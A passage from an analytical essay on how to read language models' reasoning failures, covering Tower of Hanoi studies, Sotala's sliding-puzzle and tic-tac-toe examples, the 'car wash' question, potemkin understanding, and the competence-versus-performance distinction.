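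Splitting the Tower of Hanoi into smaller steps gave mixed results. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time and see the result. Both models collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once, because they got stuck in loops and repeated moves that had already failed. Su and colleagues ran each test only once. Still, the loops are stronger evidence against general problem-solving than one mistake in a long list of moves, because a person who notices that a position has come up before will normally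 try something else.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They used fairly small models without extended reasoning. Each call to a model handled one move and received only the information needed for it. The system asked repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of any other, and threw out badly formatted replies. If a model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

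1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million moves, so the whole solution has about a 34% chance of being perfect. With k = 4, the chance rises to about 99%.

These models may have succeeded where earlier attempts failed because they never saw a long history of earlier moves, which could contain mistakes and loops. The result shows that even modest models can choose the next move in any position reliably enough for the system to succeed. However, people divided the task into steps and designed the voting, so the result gives little evidence about whether a model could have organised the work itself.

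Newer models still collapse on some puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 types of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each level. On Tents, Lightup, Keen and Dominosa, GPT-5 solved every puzzle at the three lower levels and none at the hardest. On some other types, it wrote less for the hardest puzzles than for medium ones, as the models in Apple's study did. Its results on Solo, a version of sudoku, are hard to interpret as a limit on ability. It failed all five easy puzzles but solved all five at the next level and four of the five hardest. It wrote only about 800 tokens on the easy ones, so it may have misread them or stopped too soon.

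### From puzzles to reasoning in general

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, thought Apple's results were devastating. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he connected them to an argument he had been making since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He pointed out that an AI program solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957, that first-year students routinely program solutions, and that Claude got fewer than 80% of seven-disk puzzles right. He thought such models were very unlikely to lead to AGI.

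Marcus recognised that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, which weakens the argument. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, so human error is no excuse. Mirzadeh instead told him that the Apple team expected models to have limits, but judged from the models' written reasoning that their process wasn't logical.

Mirzadeh's reply is more relevant to general learning. Marcus's standard is a requirement for reliability. It is reasonable for a machine that runs a power grid, but it would exclude anyone who has ever lost count during a long task, however quickly they learn.

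Marcus argued in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026) that a robotics study from Tufts University had vindicated Apple's paper. The study compared models that control robots through vision and language with a hybrid that also had a conventional planning program. The hybrid solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, against 34% for the best of the other models. It had not trained on a four-block version but still solved it 78% of the time, while the others always failed. This is good evidence that a planner helps with this puzzle. But people built the planner into the hybrid, so its success doesn't show that it is a better general learner.

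Chan objected to drawing conclusions about reasoning in general from any such puzzle. He argued that critics often assume a system either has a fully general method or only matches patterns. On that assumption, failing at one simple procedure is enough to show that a model doesn't reason. But people rely on learned rules of thumb all the time. They catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians work largely by intuition. Any reasoner with limited time and memory has to take such shortcuts, so Chan thinks we should ask how well a model's shortcuts work on the problems we care about.

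He added that he couldn't write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake either. He would write a program instead, which the models in Apple's study could also do. A model that explains the procedure and writes correct code for it understands the puzzle in at least one important sense, even if it can't list every move.

Chan thought language models were open to criticism, but that a good argument for a fundamental limit would need a strong trend across many tasks or a proof that applies in practice. It would also need to explain why models can still write software and hold conversations, and why researchers won't overcome the limit as they have many earlier ones.

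This is a strong reply to the claim that the models can't reason at all. It is less effective against the weaker claim that their skills are narrower than they look, because Wu and McCoy found that in 2023 the shortcuts often carried over badly.

### Reading a gap between two versions

The best of these experiments are much better evidence than a single wrong answer. A screenshot of a model miscounting siblings doesn't show whether the model fails that question 5% of the time or 95%. Repeated trials give a rate, and comparison with the original version rules out some explanations, such as a general weakness at arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues also predicted which versions would be harder. If models depend on common text, a shift of 12 should cause more trouble than a shift of 13, whereas a general decoding method would handle both equally well.

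But a fair comparison requires two equally hard versions of a problem, which are difficult to construct. Base 11 has one more digit to remember than base 10. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues raised both problems and suggested that people have the competence to handle changed rules, even if they need more time to perform well.

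A variation may be harder than the original problem, so it helps to measure how much worse people do on it too. Suppose people's accuracy fell from 98% in base 10 to 80% in base 9, while a model's fell from 98% to 39%. Judging by people's drop, 18 of the model's 59 lost points could be due to difficulty, which leaves 41 to explain. If people's accuracy also fell to 39%, the model's drop would not be evidence that it was less general than people.

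A model can be partly general even if it does worse on variations of familiar problems and people don't. GPT-4 got 38.6% of the base 9 sums right. It should have got almost none right if it had only stored the answers to base 10 sums, and done about as well as in base 10 if it had always used a fully general method. Its score rose to 88.4% with examples, which suggests that it had a method that works in other bases but didn't apply it reliably.

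Changing only a puzzle's name almost completely avoids the problem that a variation may also be harder. River Crossing is an old puzzle better known as "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands". Chan noticed that models did much better on the three-pair version when he used one of those names than when he called the characters actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right solution even though their written reasoning had not reached it. The rules and the number of moves were the same, so the models most likely remembered a published solution. Chan considered this the best argument for Apple's side.

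## Single surprising failures and what they show about understanding

Few people read controlled experiments, but anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot failing an easy question. In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, although he needed the car at the car wash. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that sceptics took such answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

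A gotcha failure is a striking error on a question most people find easy, offered as proof that a model doesn't understand. One such error can't prove that, because a general learner can also make mistakes. But the objection has a better form.

### Failures that are surprising given everything else

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), the writer Kaj Sotala argued that models' failures on simple tasks suggest that what they learn doesn't generalise. He accepted that developers could easily train models to do every task on his list, but he thought models that can do so much else should already manage tasks this simple without that training. If he is right that their learning doesn't generalise, they will also struggle with anything really new. He added that if a later model succeeded at all his examples, it would not change his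 mind at all.

His main example is a sliding puzzle. A piece can move one square up, down, left or right into an empty square, and the solver has to find the smallest number of moves from the start to the target.

| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

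The answer is 15. Leaf, Bell and Flower are each three steps from their targets, and Sun, Snake and Star are each two steps away. Any solution therefore takes at least 15 moves, and a 15-move solution exists.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length, wrote that it had double-checked its solution, and then moved Snake into a square that Flower already occupied. Pieces disappeared from its diagrams and later reappeared. When Sotala asked about the move, Claude reworded it, but the move was still illegal. Four other models each moved a piece diagonally, and GPT-4.5 stated that the minimum was 30.

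But when Sotala described this kind of puzzle in general terms and asked how to approach it, Claude named a suitable search method. He then gave it the actual puzzle, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. So Claude knew how to solve the puzzle but didn't use that knowledge until Sotala asked about the method.

In another example, a player repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe in one conversation, always with the same fork, a move that threatens to complete two lines at once. When the player urged o1 to try something different, it seemed to choose new moves at random, and some were mirror images of moves that had already failed. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move from winning. This case is more relevant to general learning than the sliding puzzle, because o1 had repeated chances to learn from the same mistake and learned very little.

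Sotala thinks models often apply a stock pattern without checking that it fits. When he and Claude were planning a story about federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, Claude suggested that the agents pose as health inspectors, although they had the legal authority to walk in. The car wash answer looks like the same kind of mistake. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls it salience bias, in which the model focuses on the stated distance and overlooks the unstated need to bring the car.

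### How other models did

Readers tried Sotala's puzzles on other models. o1, o3 and o4-mini-high all found the 15-move answer to the sliding puzzle, at least two of them by writing a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search but didn't run it, and answered 23 moves. GPT-5 still lost to the usual fork at tic-tac-toe, but the version that reasons before answering blocked it.

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the car wash question ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave the right answer, to drive, every time, and 33 never did. In an earlier run, Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer for an absurd reason, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving.

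A model could therefore say "drive" without noticing that the car must be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 100 pairs of questions about everyday choices. One question in each pair has an unstated requirement, and a small change in the other removes it. For example, someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. The researchers measured how often each model chose the option that the requirement calls for, such as driving.

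| | Requirement applies (%) | Requirement removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| People | 96 | 10 |

A perfect solver would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second. Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it acted on nonexistent requirements nearly twice as often as people did. DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart about as well as people did. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers kept only pairs on which most of their human raters agreed.

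Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. Distance would make no difference to a model that had worked out that the car must be there, but all seven leaned less towards walking as the distance grew, much as they did when the destination was a coffee shop. Six switched from walking to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but it only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. For these models, the need to bring the car was only one consideration among several.

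### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, developed a general argument about failures like these and a way to measure them. They argue that because people misunderstand things in only a few ways, a short exam can show that a person understands something. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two good questions will expose the mistake. They define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that nobody who misunderstands the concept in a human way can answer without a mistake.

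A model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does and still pass the exam. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. The argument requires only a weaker condition, that no misunderstanding a model could have would let it pass.

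"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but the models often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce one, and then recognised that its own lines didn't rhyme. The "potemkin rate", based on how often models failed such tasks after defining the concept correctly, was 0.55 for judging whether something was an example of the concept and 0.40 for both producing and editing examples.

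The first of these figures, 0.55, is double the actual error rate, so models were wrong about 28% of the time. The researchers doubled it because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no judgements right, and they wanted 1 to mean "no better than chance". According to the paper's explanation of the table, the other two figures are not doubled, so 0.40 means models were wrong 40% of the time.

In another test, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later to classify what they had produced. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, which the paper again doubles and reports as 0.22. The reasoning models were much more consistent, with o3-mini contradicting itself less than 2% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-R1, also a consistent reasoning model, was no better than the rest at using concepts, so a model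 can be consistent and still use concepts incorrectly.

A more serious weakness is that no people took the test. The researchers only looked through the models' mistakes and judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make them. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one in a simple game. If people who gave correct definitions also got 30% of the tasks wrong, the models' results would look far less strange.

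Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether a harder exam that also required some correct uses of the concept would help. It improved later results only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right, and a solver who is right 90% of the time would get ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

Their argument also weakens the gotcha objection. When an adult can't answer an easy question, we infer that she can't answer harder ones either, because people usually learn the easier skill first. If models misunderstand in unfamiliar ways, we can't assume that their skills come in the same order, and a model that tells someone to walk to the car wash might still be able to plan a wedding.

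### Knowing something and showing it

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the ability a system has, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines as they do to babies and animals. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they do seem to know that things fall. Yet they drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know this, perhaps because they have poor control of their hands.

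*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things that can hide a language model's abilities, including the format of the prompt, limits on the output and the way text is split into tokens. If a model receives "strawberry" as two or three tokens instead of ten letters, it has to recall the spelling of each token to count the r's. A mistake there reflects how the model takes in text and is only weak evidence about whether it can count.

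Some tests also require a skill other than the one they are meant to measure. Some critics argued that models lack the basic principles of language because the models failed to draw a syntax tree for a complicated sentence. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) replies that his five-year-old can't draw one either but speaks perfectly well.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that failure always means a missing ability. Besides extra demands like the syntax tree, they describe two other causes of failure. The first is too little computation. One experimental model, asked what was too big in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, wrongly chose "jars" after a few internal steps but chose "glow sticks" after more. The second is interference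 between processes. Small transformers can learn a general method for a kind of addition and still give wrong answers because memorised sums interfere with it.

Interference would explain some of the car wash failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, and then recommended walking. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question correctly in all 100 trials when the prompt included instructions to reason in a set way. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it was right in 0% to 30% of trials. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the failures can't show that it was unable to do the reasoning.

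Millière and Rathkopf warn against a second bias, which is to dismiss a model's success because it used a different method from ours. A network that correctly adds any two numbers can add, even if its procedure is unfamiliar.

A defender could use these replies to excuse any failure, though, by blaming some unnamed obstacle. An obstacle should count only if removing it makes a difference. In Firestone's example, a chimpanzee might fail to learn English only because it has the wrong kind of throat, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language instead. It learned some words but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that it lacked the ability to learn a language than a failure to speak would be.

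The distinction is also of limited use in judging a general learner, because recognising when to use what one knows is part of learning. Claude knew how to search for the shortest solution to Sotala's puzzle, but if a person has to remind a model of the right method each time, the person is doing some of the work. A reader of Sotala's essay pointed out, though, that most students also fail to apply what they learned in school to new problems unless explicitly prompted.

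### Unequal tests

Sometimes people do better than models because the people had more help. In a sentence that begins "The lawyers that the banker near the windows", the next word should be "trusts", to agree with "banker", but the two plural nouns make it easy to write "trust" by mistake. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled such sentences better than language models did, and that models did worse than chance on the hardest kind.

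In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) noted that the human participants had practised on 40 trials with feedback after every answer, while the models had seen no instructions or examples. He gave Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, two correct sentences with simpler structures before each question. It then made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with eight such sentences its error rate was below 10% in all of them. His reanalysis of the human results suggested that, even after training, people were close to guessing when they first saw the hardest sentences.

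The comparison still isn't perfect, since the people read Italian and the models read English. But the original failure came largely from the test, which gave the models no instructions, so nothing indicated that they should write careful grammar rather than, say, imitate a hurried forum comment.

One reader made Sotala's test fairer in the opposite way, by putting himself under a model's restrictions. He solved the sliding puzzle using only typed text, without erasing mistakes or copying and pasting. He tried to move a piece into an occupied square, forgot a move he had just made, and once confused the current position with the target. Slips like these had made Claude look so confused. But he noticed his slips and went back, and he eventually found a 15-move solution that he was 80% sure of. Claude didn't go back even when Sotala pointed to the exact move, so the comparison doesn't explain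 away that part of the failure.

### Errors that people make

Many people accept that if all students read, and some people who read write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer accept the argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". The two arguments have the same form, and neither is valid. In one well-known study, people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

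In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave such problems to people and to several language models. Both were more accurate when the logically correct answer agreed with common sense. So when a model does worse on a test once the premises contradict common sense, it shares that weakness with people.

Researchers have also tested language models on a well-known card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but most people choose D and 3, and even mathematics students and professional mathematicians have scored below 50% on this abstract version. Many more people get it right when the rule is about who may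 drink alcohol. Large models generally did better than people at this puzzle, and they made different errors.

People don't conclude from the card puzzle that mathematicians can't reason, or from optical illusions that people don't understand length. Two equal lines can look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. A reader suggested that Sotala's examples might be something like illusions for language models. Sotala replied that illusions are odd edge cases, whereas these failures seem central to how models reason.

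The car wash evidence partly supports each of them. In a broader test by Li and colleagues, 14 models were right 61.5% of the time when the hidden requirement was that something had to be at the destination, and 82% to 93% of the time for other hidden requirements. So the weakness was concentrated in one kind of problem, as an illusion would be. But it also affected questions about gas stations and tyre shops, so it isn't limited to the car wash question.

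Critics sometimes compare models with an idealised person. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. On the car wash question, 28.5% of the 10,000 people in Wunderlich's comparison wrongly said to walk. Some were probably clicking without thinking, but a model's quick answer may be excusable for the same reason. In *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2025) found that some of models' apparently catastrophic mistakes about everyday situations resemble human ones.

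Not every language model failure can be excused on the grounds that people make mistakes too. People rarely lose at tic-tac-toe to the same trick many times in a row, and hardly any adult would concede when they had a winning move available.

### How many failures to expect

Gotcha failures reach us because somebody went looking for them. Suppose a model gets only 0.1% of easy questions wrong, and people try 5,000 of them. The expected number of failures is

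5,000 × 0.001 = 5

and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

Suppose a much worse model gets 10% of easy questions wrong. It will fail about 500 times, so at least one failure is practically certain. If you hear only that somebody found a failure, the likelihood ratio between the worse model and the better one is 1 ÷ 0.993, or about 1.007, so you have learned almost nothing about which model it is. If you had instead picked one easy question in advance and the model failed it, the ratio would be 0.1 ÷ 0.001, or 100, even though the screenshot of the failure could be identical.

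In practice, people ask far more than 5,000 questions. Lupyan says ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. If each asked one easy question a week, an error rate of 0.1% would produce 800,000 failures a week, and people would share the funniest ones.

The total count, however, easily separates the two models, since one fails 5 questions in 5,000 and the other fails 500. The pattern of failures also matters. Five unrelated failures may be occasional slips, but if all five are on questions about bringing an object along, that suggests a specific weakness. Chance is not a plausible explanation when a model fails the same question in ten runs out of ten, as 33 models did with the car wash question.

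But even those repeated runs don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the question became famous because models got it wrong. The scenarios written by Li and colleagues have a similar limitation. Each one sets an obvious cue against a hidden requirement, so they measure how often models fall for this type of trick, which most requests for advice don't contain.

### Whether later fixes count

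Sotala is right that success on a published example can be worthless as evidence, since a developer may have trained the model on it. Fixes that don't change the weights can be just as shallow. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on Li and colleagues' broader set of questions with hidden requirements, but on the paired questions it didn't improve the model's ability to identify whether a requirement applied.

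But Sotala goes too far in saying that success on his examples would provide no evidence. OpenAI had released o1 before he published the sliding puzzle, so it can't have trained the model on his essay. o1 solved the puzzle by writing a search program without being prompted to, whereas Claude had done so only after a hint. This is direct evidence against the inability Sotala described, and suggests he might have drawn a weaker conclusion if he had also tested o1 on the puzzle.

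Success on unpublished cases is even better evidence. After GPT-5's reasoning version blocked the tic-tac-toe fork, the same person lost to it at three-dimensional tic-tac-toe on a 4×4×4 grid. This was only one game, and the person admitted to probably not playing well, but a developer patching an embarrassing failure would be unlikely to include that variant. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 provide the same kind of evidence on a much larger scale.

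Sotala initially put the probability that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture at 70%, but lowered it to 30% at most after discussing it with readers. He changed his mind because a model could learn a general habit of checking whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted something earlier. Such a habit would catch many different errors, including ones that no developer had thought of.

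In the same discussion, eggsyntax warned that people keep naming things language models can't do and that newer models often do them a few months later. Sotala replied that he was instead predicting that models would keep showing puzzling new deficiencies in tasks they hadn't been trained on. A later comment described one such failure, in which Claude Opus 4 was checking whether a coach's messages stayed within ten sentences and reported that some broke the limit because they had fewer than ten.

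Sotala's prediction is a poor test of his view because it is almost sure to come true. If enough people search, they will keep finding new failures in any imperfect system. A riskier prediction would be that the failure rate on a random sample of easy, unpublished questions will stay roughly the same as models improve. If that rate fell steadily, it would count heavily against his view, even if strange examples kept appearing.

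### The whack-a-mole argument

During Abram Demski's live debate with Tsvi, an attendee named Mateusz made a related argument against Demski's view. Whenever Tsvi names a shortcoming of language models, Demski can suggest a way around it, and then Tsvi can name another. Mateusz compared this to whack-a-mole. He argued that at some point Demski should expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet, and that to be confident that very capable AI is near, Demski would need an understanding of intelligence that accounts for them all in advance.

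Demski gave two replies. The first was that people working to make AI more capable can fail to fix a weakness and try again as often as they like. (He thinks AI safety is harder because, with a superintelligent system, the first failure could be fatal.) The second was that they don't need to fix every weakness themselves. If models become good enough at AI research, they can take over and speed up the work on the remaining weaknesses.

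Those are good reasons to expect progress to continue, but they don't show that models are general learners. If developers had to find and repair each weakness separately, the system would fit the narrow view very well, however fast they worked, because the developers would be doing much of the learning.

The two views differ on whether fixing one failure also fixes others. If training a model to notice that the car must be at the car wash also stops it from sending someone to the tyre shop without their flat tyre, the model has learned something about errands. If it also stops suggesting that federal agents disguise themselves to enter a building they may legally enter, it has learned something broader. Researchers could measure this by fixing one published failure and testing the model on a hidden collection of others.

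### When a failure does count

A failure is good evidence of a missing ability when it persists after testers have removed other likely causes. Firestone gives an example from image recognition, in which researchers trained nine networks to say whether two shapes were the same or different. People find this trivial, but the networks performed at chance or only slightly above it. The pictures had no detail too fine for people to see, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and the networks could learn other relations between the same kinds of shape, such as whether one enclosed the other. These networks did seem unable to learn the same-different relation efficiently.

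Testers of a language model should reword the question, give the model time to reason, and let it use the tools it would normally have. They should include a version in which the tempting answer is correct, like the gift card question, and give people the same test under similar conditions. If the model still does much worse than people, the result is evidence against that model having the ability. It is weaker evidence about language models as a class, since a different or newer one may pass.

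However, even a general learner may do badly at first, so a missing ability isn't yet a failure to learn. The strongest evidence against the claim that models are general learners is failure that continues after clear correction and repeated practice. The tic-tac-toe games came closest to this. o1 had the rules, a record of every earlier loss and a player telling it to change its approach, and it still kept losing to the same fork. Almost any child who knew the rules would have learned to block it after a few games.
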